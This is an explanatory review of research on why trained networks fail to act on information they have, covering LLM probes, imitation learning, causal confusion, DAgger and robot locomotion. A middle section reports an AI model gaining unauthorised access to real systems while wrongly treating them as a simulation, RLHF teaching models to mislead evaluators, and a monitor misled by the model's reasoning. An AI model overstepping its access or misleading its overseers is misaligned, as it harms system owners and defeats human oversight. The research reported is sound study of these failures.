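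The size of such a gap also depends on the measure. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether a model could recognise hazards in medical cases written by physicians. The model's answers identified 45.1% of the hazards, while a probe scored 98.2% on AUROC, the probability of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points. However, the two figures measure different things, and a model can rank cases well but still miss hazards because its threshold for raising an alarm is too high.

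Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a threshold problem of this kind. They asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. An internal probe had a ranking score of 0.964, and the model's output probabilities for "yes" over "no" scored 0.887. Requiring a higher probability before accepting a "yes" raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

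Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output probabilities. In models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ranking score shrank to about 0.01. The small model already had the same bias before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so Villuri and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences did not cause it. A gap between a model's internal information and its answers does not by itself show that the training signal was wrong.

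*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds that probes have an advantage only on questions about common misconceptions. On those, probes had ranking scores of 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that use the model's outputs. The two approaches did about equally well on three standard question sets. A wrong training signal could explain this, because language models are first trained to predict text written by people, and that text repeats the misconceptions.

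Later training can also change how a model uses the information it has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' answers did not distinguish them, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Probes were also already near-perfect at identifying which statements containing negations were true, and there post-training corrected the answers of several models that had been getting them wrong.

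### Choosing a different action from the one the reasoning supports

A network can also write out the right calculation and then not act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a game in which a language model repeatedly chooses between buttons with different average payouts. A good player has to try enough buttons to find the best one. They told a 27-billion-parameter model to use a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to buttons tried less often, and then to press the button with the highest total.

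The model's written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when the calculation was correct, the model chose the best-scoring button it had already tried 58% of the time, and the best button overall only 21% of the time. The model had the information in its own text, so neither missing input nor a failed calculation explains these choices.

Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the results of their actions. This reduced both models' losses from poor choices. The 2-billion-parameter model also tried 12% more of the available buttons. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss.

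The models still explored too little, even though the reward was accurate. An extra point for trying each new button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. This suggests that accurately rewarding results may not be enough if the reward does little to encourage a necessary step. The experiment doesn't show how far reinforcement learning would close the original gap, because the researchers measured that gap only in the larger model.

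### Models that discounted evidence that their surroundings were real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a more serious failure to act on available information. Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they received a great deal of evidence that the outside systems were real.

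The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one decision point, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change significantly. Telling the model unambiguously that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came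 immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

It is unclear whether a wrong training signal caused this behaviour. Anthropic found milder examples of biased reasoning in about 2–3% of the model's training episodes, such as arguments that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, one would expect it to become more common during reinforcement learning, but it did not. Many training environments really were simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards assuming they were in one. In that case, distribution shift would be part of the explanation.

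The choice of training tasks affected how biased the model's reasoning was. Anthropic had developed some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more useful, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model scored about 2.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased reasoning.

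### Can better evaluation repair the signal?

The most direct fix is to reward correctness itself. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares an imperfect reward with a reward for correctness on question answering and programming. The model received the correctness reward only if its answer was right or its program passed every test.

Training on the accurate reward made the models correct more often, and the share of wrong responses that people approved rose much less than with the imperfect reward. In programming, people also became better at judging how confident to be. In question answering, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward covered only the final answer. Many evaluators said they were unsure.

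This supports Wei's view that training works best on tasks that are easy to verify. But such training requires known answers or a good set of tests, and a program that passes every test but fails on other inputs would still get the full reward.

Where no such check exists, training could take the evaluator's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their installation examples, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, while the adjusted method found the best one in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons contained too little information to determine the right policy. With real people, engineers would have to estimate what each evaluator believes. Small errors in that estimate are guaranteed to cause only small errors in the result only if the comparisons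 contain enough information.

An AI assistant could instead help evaluators see more, but the network may be able to deceive the assistant in the same way. More information helps an evaluator only if the network can't use it to mislead them. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it came to believe that the surroundings were simulated and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

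A small number of correct labels can sometimes change how a model uses its information, but the improvement may not carry over to other situations. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some by people and some by AI, to a model's training data. The model became better at recognising AI authorship in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to judge human-written chat messages as more likely than AI-written ones to be by an AI.

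## Can extra information make a trained controller worse?

A policy trained to imitate an expert can perform worse when it is given more information, even though the best possible rule could ignore the addition. Researchers have found this in video games, simulated driving and robot arms. The extra information often reveals what the expert did a moment earlier, and repeating that action is an easy way to predict the next one. The worse policy may even score higher on held-out recordings of the expert.

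### Why small mistakes can grow

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions from the expert's recorded observations. A driving policy, for example, might learn to predict a driver's steering and braking from camera images. Training works much as it does for an image classifier, with one desired output for each input.

In use, however, the policy's actions affect what it observes next, so its own mistakes can cause a distribution shift. If it steers slightly too far to one side, the camera shows a view that may be rare or absent in the expert's recordings, and another mistake becomes more likely.

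Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and after its first mistake, every later step is also wrong. It will take an average of 4.9 wrong steps in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If it always recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the general result that the total error of behavioural cloning can grow in proportion to εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. If an expert also labels the situations that the policy's own actions lead to, as in the DAgger method, this can fall to εT, as long as the policy can recover from its mistakes. A low error rate on recordings is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will perform over long runs, and *Physical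 AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends testing policies on complete tasks as well.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Both receive the view through the windscreen, but one also receives an image of the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the network without the dashboard image drives well, but the other drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

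The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts the driver's next action very well because someone who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. Suppose the driver starts or stops braking once every five seconds, and the recording contains ten frames per second. The action changes in only one frame out of 50, so a rule that repeats the previous action is right in 98% of frames, including those held out from training. But if a car following this rule sets off without braking, it will never brake, even for a pedestrian.

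De Haan and colleagues call it causal confusion when a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies or follows the expert's action instead of what caused it. Image classifiers learn similar shortcuts, but here the policy's own actions control the misleading clue. If the policy fails to brake when it should, the light stays off, and so the policy continues not to brake.

### Adding the previous action to the input

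De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown.

For each task, two policies with the same architecture learned from the same demonstrations. One policy also received the expert's previous action. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen, which the other policy's images lacked. In MountainCar and Hopper, it was an additional input value, and the other policy received random noise instead.

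All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert demonstrations. Policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward.

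The extra input in these tests was artificial, but a record of the past can have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in a nearly photorealistic video game. The policies received an overhead view of the road, with or without the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
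| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on all three measures. The collision figures varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55). De Haan and colleagues interpret the difference as causal confusion, an explanation Wang and colleagues did not give.

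### Finding out which inputs matter

Recordings alone may not show whether the expert responds to the brake light. One could find out by switching the light on independently of the brakes and checking whether the expert's behaviour changes. De Haan and colleagues base their remedy on this idea, which they call targeted intervention.

They first represent each observation as a list of n features. Each feature either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2^n possible sets of causes. They then train a single network on the demonstrations, switching features off at random, and include which ones are off in the network's input, so that it learns a policy for every set.

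The researchers then run some of these policies and record the total reward each one earns. A linear regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward, and the features with positive estimates form the final set. With 30 features there are more than a billion possible sets, but the regression estimates only about 30 weights. If an expert is available, the researchers can instead ask what they would do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

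On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. DAgger, using expert questions alone, needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, trying policies out worked but asking the expert did not. The researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

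The method needs features that each describe one aspect of the scene. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar features, the score after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165. However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) that separate features are unnecessary, and they applied the method to ordinary image features.

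Chen and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay on the table. When they removed the irrelevant cubes, the success rate of a standard policy fell from 89% to 23%. With their method, it was 82%. Choosing features at random gave 48%, so the search for useful features accounted for much but not all of the improvement.

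Targeted intervention adds evidence about which inputs to trust, beyond what the original demonstrations provide. This evidence comes from the rewards or the expert's answers, much as it comes from balanced examples when researchers retrain the last layer of an image classifier.

### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer and colleagues agree that these policies fail but reject de Haan and colleagues' causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues treat the expert's previous observation and action as a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so makes them appear related. Spencer and colleagues object that the learner can see both the previous observation and the previous action, so they cannot hide the true relationship between observations and actions.

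They argue that behavioural cloning would recover the expert's rule if the network could represent that rule and had unlimited data covering every situation. In the driving example, repeating the previous action is wrong in 2% of frames and the expert's rule is never wrong, so enough data should favour the expert's rule.

On this view, the original errors come from limited data or an unsuitable network, and feedback then multiplies them. Spencer and colleagues call the result covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct response to each input stays the same.

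| | Causal confusion | Covariate shift driven by feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Why the policy fails | It relies on effects of past actions | Its remaining errors lead to situations where it makes more errors |
| When it should succeed | When it uses only the true causes of the expert's actions | When the data cover the situations it will meet and the network can represent the expert's rule |
| Recommended remedy | Find the true causes and ignore other inputs | Match the training data to the situations the policy meets |

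Spencer and colleagues recommend different remedies depending on the difficulty of the task:

- If the network can represent the expert's rule, collect as much data as possible.
- If it can't, but the expert occasionally visits every situation the policy will meet, use a simulator to find out where the policy goes and give more weight to expert examples from there. An example from a situation that the policy meets 20 times as often as the expert did would count 20 times as much.
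- If the policy reaches situations that the expert never visits, ask the expert what to do there.

Spencer and colleagues also repeated some of the standard tests with 25 expert runs per task. On MountainCar, the policy scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, so the extra input did no harm. The expert scored −99.6. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, though the scores varied widely. They attribute earlier poor results to weaker optimisation and a different choice of network. Because plain cloning did so well on these tests, there was little room to see whether reweighting the examples would help.

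De Haan and colleagues' results partly support this view, since more demonstrations closed the gap on some tasks. But a guarantee that requires unlimited data is little use to an engineer with a few hundred demonstrations, and removing a misleading input can help a lot. Both sides agree that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the expert responds to something the learner can't observe.

### A shortcut that more data cannot remove

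*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where copying an input solves the training problem exactly. A small module corrects the actions of a large robot model whose parameters stay fixed. When a human operator takes over, the module learns from the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model proposed.

The module's target is a_h − a_b, where a_h is the operator's action and a_b is the action the large model proposes. The robot carries out a_b plus the module's output. If the large model proposes moving 5 mm and the operator moves 2 mm, the target is −3 mm.

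If the module receives a_b as an input, it can subtract a_b exactly, which cancels the large model's contribution, and learn to predict a_h from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that learning a correction is equivalent to learning a complete policy. Every correction Δ corresponds to a complete policy a_b + Δ with the same error on every example, and every complete policy f corresponds to a correction f − a_b. This is true for any training set, so more data cannot remove the shortcut.

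In a simulated task where a robot places a thermal pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own. Adding a correction module raised the success rate to 95.0% when the module did not receive the proposed action, but lowered it to 40.0% when the module did.

This is compatible with Spencer and colleagues' argument about unlimited data. A module that learns the operator's actions from scratch could become a good policy with enough examples and capacity, but in the experiment a small module had to relearn the whole task from a limited number of corrections. The theorem also applies only to this design, where the copied input is part of the training target, and not to brake lights or past observations in general.

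### When the task requires a memory

The past can't always be left out of the input. A robot searching for keys has to remember which drawers it has already opened, because a closed drawer looks the same whether or not it has been opened before. Any sufficient input must then include this history, but the history also reveals the expert's previous actions.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the resulting tendency to repeat past actions the copycat problem. The paper's remedy is to train the network to remove information about the previous action from its internal features. This worked well when the inputs were direct measurements of the robot's state, but did not help significantly when they were images. Removing one input can also make the policy rely on another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy that no longer received its last velocity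 command relied on its measured velocity instead.

Copying may not explain all the harm. *MOON* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken or written directions and keep going the wrong way after leaving the route. Most of the harm from their visual history remained when the researchers replaced the past frames with copies of the current frame or with noise, so the details of past events can't have caused that part of the harm. The remedy is to clear the history when an alarm detects that the robot is off course.

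### More accurate on expert data, less accurate in use

In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed tasks that a robot can't solve from the current observation alone. In one simulated task, it has to enter the password 1112134 on a grid of buttons whose positions change each time. After a 1, the next digit could be 1, 2 or 3, so the robot has to know how far through the password it is.

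A policy that received several past frames pressed 55.5% of the buttons in the right order. The researchers then added a second training target, the number of buttons pressed so far, which was what the policy needed to remember. The policy identified this number more accurately on held-out expert runs, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven equally likely numbers. The share of buttons pressed in the right order dropped to 19.0%.

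The network had evidently learned to recognise the number from features that were reliable only in the expert's runs. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is poor coverage, meaning that too few of the histories that occur in use resemble those in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each frame could show ten situations, there would be 100,000 possible histories of five frames. Most demonstrations show people doing the task nearly perfectly, so they include few failed grasps or repeated attempts.

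Predicting longer sequences of actions reduces the problem. Sobol Mark and colleagues compared policies that predicted the next 10 actions with policies that predicted the next 50. They trained a classifier on each policy's internal features to identify the number of buttons pressed. The classifier's error rate was 7.2 times as high on the robot's own runs as on expert runs when the policy predicted 10 actions, and 2.9 times as high when it predicted 50.

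The difference may arise because copying the last action predicts the next fraction of a second well but a longer movement poorly. Policies that predicted 50 actions but carried out only 10 before predicting again still did much better than those trained to predict 10, so the benefit came at least partly from what the network learned in training.

### Keeping only the important frames

Sobol Mark and colleagues improve coverage by giving the policy fewer past frames. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks the robot's camera about once a second for a particular event, such as an open drawer. The system stores the frame where the event begins as a keyframe, and the policy receives only the keyframes and the current frame. A robot that misses a spoonful of sugar three times has a very different full history from one that succeeds on the first try, but both have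 the same keyframes.

They tested this on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. Two of the comparison methods use four or five evenly spaced past frames, and one of these two also learns to predict the robot's past actions. The figures are success rates, except for the puzzle, where they are the average share of the task completed.

| Task | Keyframes | Current frame only | Evenly spaced past frames | Past frames and past-action prediction |
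|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in drawers | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Swap two mugs | 60.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 56.0% | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% |
| Average | 53.6% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% |

Adding evenly spaced past frames made the robot worse at two tasks that it could not do reliably without memory. In the marshmallow task, it sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Each task's figures come from only about 20 runs, but keyframes gave the best result on all four tasks.

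Someone still has to decide which events matter and write a question that detects them. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, and some failures occurred because the robot had to act before then. Keyframes also do not help with situations missing from the demonstrations. For example, the robot sometimes dropped the keys inside a drawer, and no demonstration showed how to recover from that.

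### Can more demonstrations solve the problem?

Sobol Mark and colleagues used 200 demonstrations in the main mug experiment and collected 900 in total. Adding more at first made the policy with evenly spaced past frames worse, possibly because the new demonstrations introduced more varied behaviour. As the number of demonstrations grew further, that policy caught up with the keyframe policy. This supports Spencer and colleagues' claim that enough data can remove the harm.

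*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a very simple task. An agent starts at 0 and must reach either −1 or +1 by the end of a run. It sees the correct destination only once, at a random moment, so it needs a history as long as the run to be sure of remembering it. Success fell as the runs became longer, and appeared to level off as demonstrations were added. Much more data might still improve it, but robot demonstrations are expensive to collect.

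Another option is to train on situations that experts rarely demonstrate. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds noise to expert corrections to imitate the policy's typical deviations, so the training data contain more relevant examples of recovery.

### Learning what to remember

Dashora and colleagues use vision-language models only during training. The models mark the small patches of past and current images that matter for the task. An encoder network learns to compress the full history into a list of numbers called the workspace token. A second network has to reconstruct the marked patches from this token. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a policy that receives a few recent workspace tokens and the robot's joint positions, but no raw images.

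Across three simulated tasks and one real one, this policy succeeded 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for a keyframe policy. It took about 49 milliseconds to choose its next actions, while the keyframe policy took at least 200. Dashora and colleagues used their own version of the keyframe method, so the comparison does not directly measure the system Sobol Mark and colleagues built.

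The failures suggest that extra frames can interfere with movement even when the robot's memory is correct. In a task where the robot had to open the drawer containing a cube, the keyframe policy failed by missing the handle or freezing while opening the drawer, never by choosing the wrong one.

Keyframe policies can also become too sensitive to timing. When Dashora and colleagues supplied perfectly timed keyframes in both training and use, the policy still made mistakes. Moderate random variation in the keyframe times during training made the policy succeed more often, but too much variation made it worse. Workspace tokens change smoothly over time, which Dashora and colleagues think makes the policy less sensitive to exactly when an event happens.

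Training a memory to retain useful information helped Dashora and colleagues' policy, but training a memory to predict the number of buttons made the password policy worse. The results may have differed because Dashora and colleagues' policy had no access to the raw past frames, so it had fewer misleading details to use. The tasks and training targets also differed, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

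A third method keeps the whole history but limits how much of it the policy can use at once. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, trained a policy to answer questions about past events while it learned to imitate the expert. At each step, it could retrieve only the few stored entries that seemed most relevant. In simulation it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard transformer. On real robots, the figures were 55% and 36%. In a test of different limits, the success rate fell from 52% with eight retrieved entries to 33% with 16.

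A policy can also make too little use of its history. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tested robot policies in pairs of situations where the current observation was the same but the histories called for different actions. In one task, the robot had to return an object to its original place, and it chose the correct place in only 6 of 32 runs. In another, it had to pick the right object after watching an event, and it did so in 8 of 32 runs. Swapping the histories changed the arm's movements only about a ninth as much as changing the random seed did.

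## If a hidden fact comes to light during a task, does the network use it?

Whether a network uses the fact depends on how it learned the task. If it learned only from recordings of an expert who already knew the fact, it may stick to its first guess despite strong evidence against it, and more recordings will not help. Training the network on situations its own actions lead to can fix this if the network can recover from its early mistakes. But an expert who already has the information never needs to look for it, so a network that copies the expert may not learn to look for it either.

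A hidden fact is something the learner cannot see when a task starts but may infer as the task goes on, such as the weight of a robot's load. It stays fixed throughout the task.

### A choice between five arms

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a bandit, a game named after slot machines. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version with five arms, one of which is correct for the whole episode. Each pull brings positive or negative feedback, which is sometimes wrong. The learner receives recordings of an expert who knows the correct arm and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know which arm is correct, but could find out by trying every arm often enough.

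Suppose the expert pulls a wrong arm 5% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner now plays alone, pulls an arm at random and gets negative feedback. How likely is this arm to be correct?

The expert would pull a given arm with probability 0.95 if it were correct and 0.05/4 = 0.0125 if it were not, so an expert's pull is strong evidence that the arm is correct. A random pull gives no evidence about which arm is correct, so only the feedback should count. The table shows both calculations. All five arms are equally likely at the start, so their starting probabilities cancel out.

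| | Learner treats the pull as the expert's | Learner treats the pull as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for the pulled arm | 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 | 0.3 |
| Weight for the other four arms together | 4 × 0.0125 × 0.7 = 0.035 | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 |
| Probability that the pulled arm is correct | 0.285 / 0.320 = 89% | 0.3 / 3.1 = 10% |

After an arm gives a negative result, the first learner is 89% sure that the arm is the right one. A positive result would have made it 98% sure, so the feedback has little effect. A cloned policy does what it predicts the expert would do next, so it pulls the same arm again with 85% probability. If the second result is also negative, its confidence in the arm rises to 99.6%, while the correct probability falls to about 4%.

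Each pull multiplies the odds of that arm over any other by 0.95/0.0125 = 76, and a negative result multiplies them by only 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The learner therefore usually settles on the first arm it pulls, which is correct in one episode out of five. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one setting they tested, the success rate was still one in five after 2,000 pulls.

Ortega and colleagues ran a version with a less reliable expert, who pulled the correct arm 60% of the time. One learner treated its own pulls as if the expert had made them, and in two of its three runs of 20 pulls it settled mainly on a wrong arm. Another learner treated its pulls as interventions, meaning choices made without knowledge of the hidden fact. It tried more arms, and by the end of each of its three runs it was mostly pulling the correct one.

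### Why more recordings do not help

The mistaken learner's rule is correct for the expert's recordings. When the expert pulls an arm and gets a negative result, that arm is still the correct one 89% of the time. A network that learned this rule would therefore have the lowest possible loss on held-out recordings. The rule fails only when the network acts for itself, because the history then contains its own guesses.

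Spencer and colleagues' argument for collecting more data does not apply here, because the expert's rule uses a fact that is hidden from the network at the start. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the bias remains no matter how much data there is or how powerful the network is.

Rearranging the recordings does not solve the problem. If the learner picks arm 2 where the expert picked arm 3, the recording doesn't show what feedback arm 2 would have given. Another recording might begin with arm 2, but a different arm may have been correct in that episode.

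The bias matters little if the observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. In the bandit, the learner's own pull counts as evidence, and a single negative result outweighs it only if the feedback is wrong less than 1/77 (about 1.3%) of the time. With an expert who is right 60% of the time, the limit rises to about 14%, because the learner's own pulls then count as weaker evidence.

Swamy and colleagues varied both error rates and found similarly abrupt changes. A small change in either rate could move the cloned policy from matching the expert to failing in most episodes. Cloning succeeded over a wider range of feedback errors when the expert made more mistakes. The learner that treated its pulls as its own matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. These learners applied the formulas directly, so the results describe ideal cloning, without errors from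 training a network.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

On-policy training uses situations that the learner's own actions bring about. The best-known method for imitation is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
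2. Run this policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat from step 2.

In the expert's recordings of the bandit task, the expert pulls the same arm again after 85% of negative results. When the learner pulls an arm at random and gets a negative result, the expert names that arm only 10% of the time. A network trained on these answers can learn that the feedback from its own pull is evidence about which arm to choose, but that the pull itself is not.

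Ross and colleagues designed DAgger for a different problem, the growth of small errors in unfamiliar situations. They tested it on a racing game where a kart could fall off the track. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each adding one lap.

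They also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., using an expert program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner received only its recent actions and features of the screen. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. The policy trained with DAgger could get free, and Mario travelled much further on average.

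### When can the learner catch up with the expert?

Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy training can match the expert's average reward over a long task under three conditions:

- **Identifiability:** the history eventually contains enough information to determine the rewards that depend on the hidden fact.
- **Recoverability:** an expert who took over after any mistake would lose only a limited amount of reward.
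- **Asymptotic realisability:** some policy that uses the history comes ever closer to doing as well as the expert.

Let ε be the learner's long-run error in the situations it brings about, and let H be the most reward that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. The long-run difference in average reward per step is then

expert's average − learner's average ≤ ε·H

If training brings ε to zero, the difference disappears. The learner's early mistakes do not change this result, because their share of the average shrinks as the task gets longer. The corresponding bound for cloning is the sum of its errors at every step, so it can stay large even if the later errors go to zero.

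The theorem also covers methods that don't need an expert to answer questions, as long as the learner can practise the task and compare its behaviour with the expert's. It doesn't show that gradient descent will make ε small.

Swamy and colleagues tested trained networks on two simulated running robots. In one task, the expert knew the target speed, while the learner received only a signal showing whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In the other task, the learner saw the target speed only after 200 steps. Each learner received either the latest observation or the history of the last five steps.

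Adding the history made the cloned policies worse on average in both tasks. It did not sharply reduce the DAgger policies' reward, and after enough time it helped them predict the expert's actions more accurately, which was its clearest benefit. Each result came from only four training runs.

### Robots that learn from a better-informed teacher

The strongest practical evidence that networks can use hidden facts comes from walking robots. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a four-legged robot to walk without cameras. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher in simulation. The teacher had privileged information (facts a real robot would not have), including the shape of the ground, its friction and the forces on the feet.

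A student network then learned from the teacher. It received only measurements of the robot's joints and body motion, from up to the past two seconds. Lee and colleagues trained it with DAgger, in which the student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the right action for each situation. The student also learned to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the terrain.

The real robot walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation, none of which had appeared in the simulation. Two robots completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without the walking policy failing once.

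When a front foot hit a step, the student raised that foot higher on its next stride. The left front foot's maximum height rose from 12.9 cm on flat ground to 22.5 cm. Lee and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal values, and the reconstructed ground in front of the robot rose after the collision. The student's commands also remained sensitive to the joint measurements from the moment of impact, which suggests that the student used them to control the foot.

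Longer histories made the robot better at climbing steps, especially with its hind legs, but made little difference on smooth slopes. During a sideways push, a student with two seconds of history strayed 35.5% less from its path than one with a single measurement. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with 0.4 seconds of history by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. It failed to walk on a slope or climb a step, although the same network succeeded when trained with a teacher.

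Robots can also adapt to changes in their own bodies. In *RMA* (2021), researchers threw a 5 kg load onto the back of a running robot. The network's estimate of the robot's physical conditions changed, and the robot roughly recovered its normal stride. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that a robot with a locked leg or a 5 kg load adapted within half a second, while non-adaptive methods failed.

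Researchers now train humanoid robots in similar ways. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) uses DAgger to train a camera-based student with a recurrent memory. *VIRAL* (2025) mixes situations reached by the teacher with those reached by the student. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) combines DAgger with reinforcement learning, which gets 90% of the weight in the last part of training.

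### When the teacher knows too much

A student can't use a fact that its history does not reveal. In *PTLD*, Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026) studied a robot hand that has to turn an object. A network given only the hand's joint measurements estimated changes in the object's orientation with an average error of 0.95 radians (about 54 degrees). Adding touch sensors reduced the error to 0.26 radians (about 15 degrees). When the hand had to turn the object to a series of target orientations, it reached 57% more targets with touch than without.

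The teacher may also rely on distinctions that do not matter for the task. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a robot had to insert a peg that fitted equally well in several orientations. An earlier teacher distinguished between these orientations, but its student could not tell them apart and succeeded about 55% of the time. A new teacher treated them as equivalent, and its student succeeded 98–99% of the time in simulation. The new teacher also received a different kind of input, so the comparison does not show how much removing the distinction helped.

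In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) train the camera-based policy directly by reinforcement learning instead of having it copy a teacher's actions. The policy starts from a pretrained vision network. Only the critic, which estimates future reward during training, receives the simulator's hidden information.

In simulation, this policy inserted a peg 82.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a student trained with DAgger. On a real robot, the rates were 66.7% and 23.3%. The two methods used the same amount of computing power and similar networks. A student that seems in simulation to have learned the task from its teacher may therefore still depend heavily on the training conditions.

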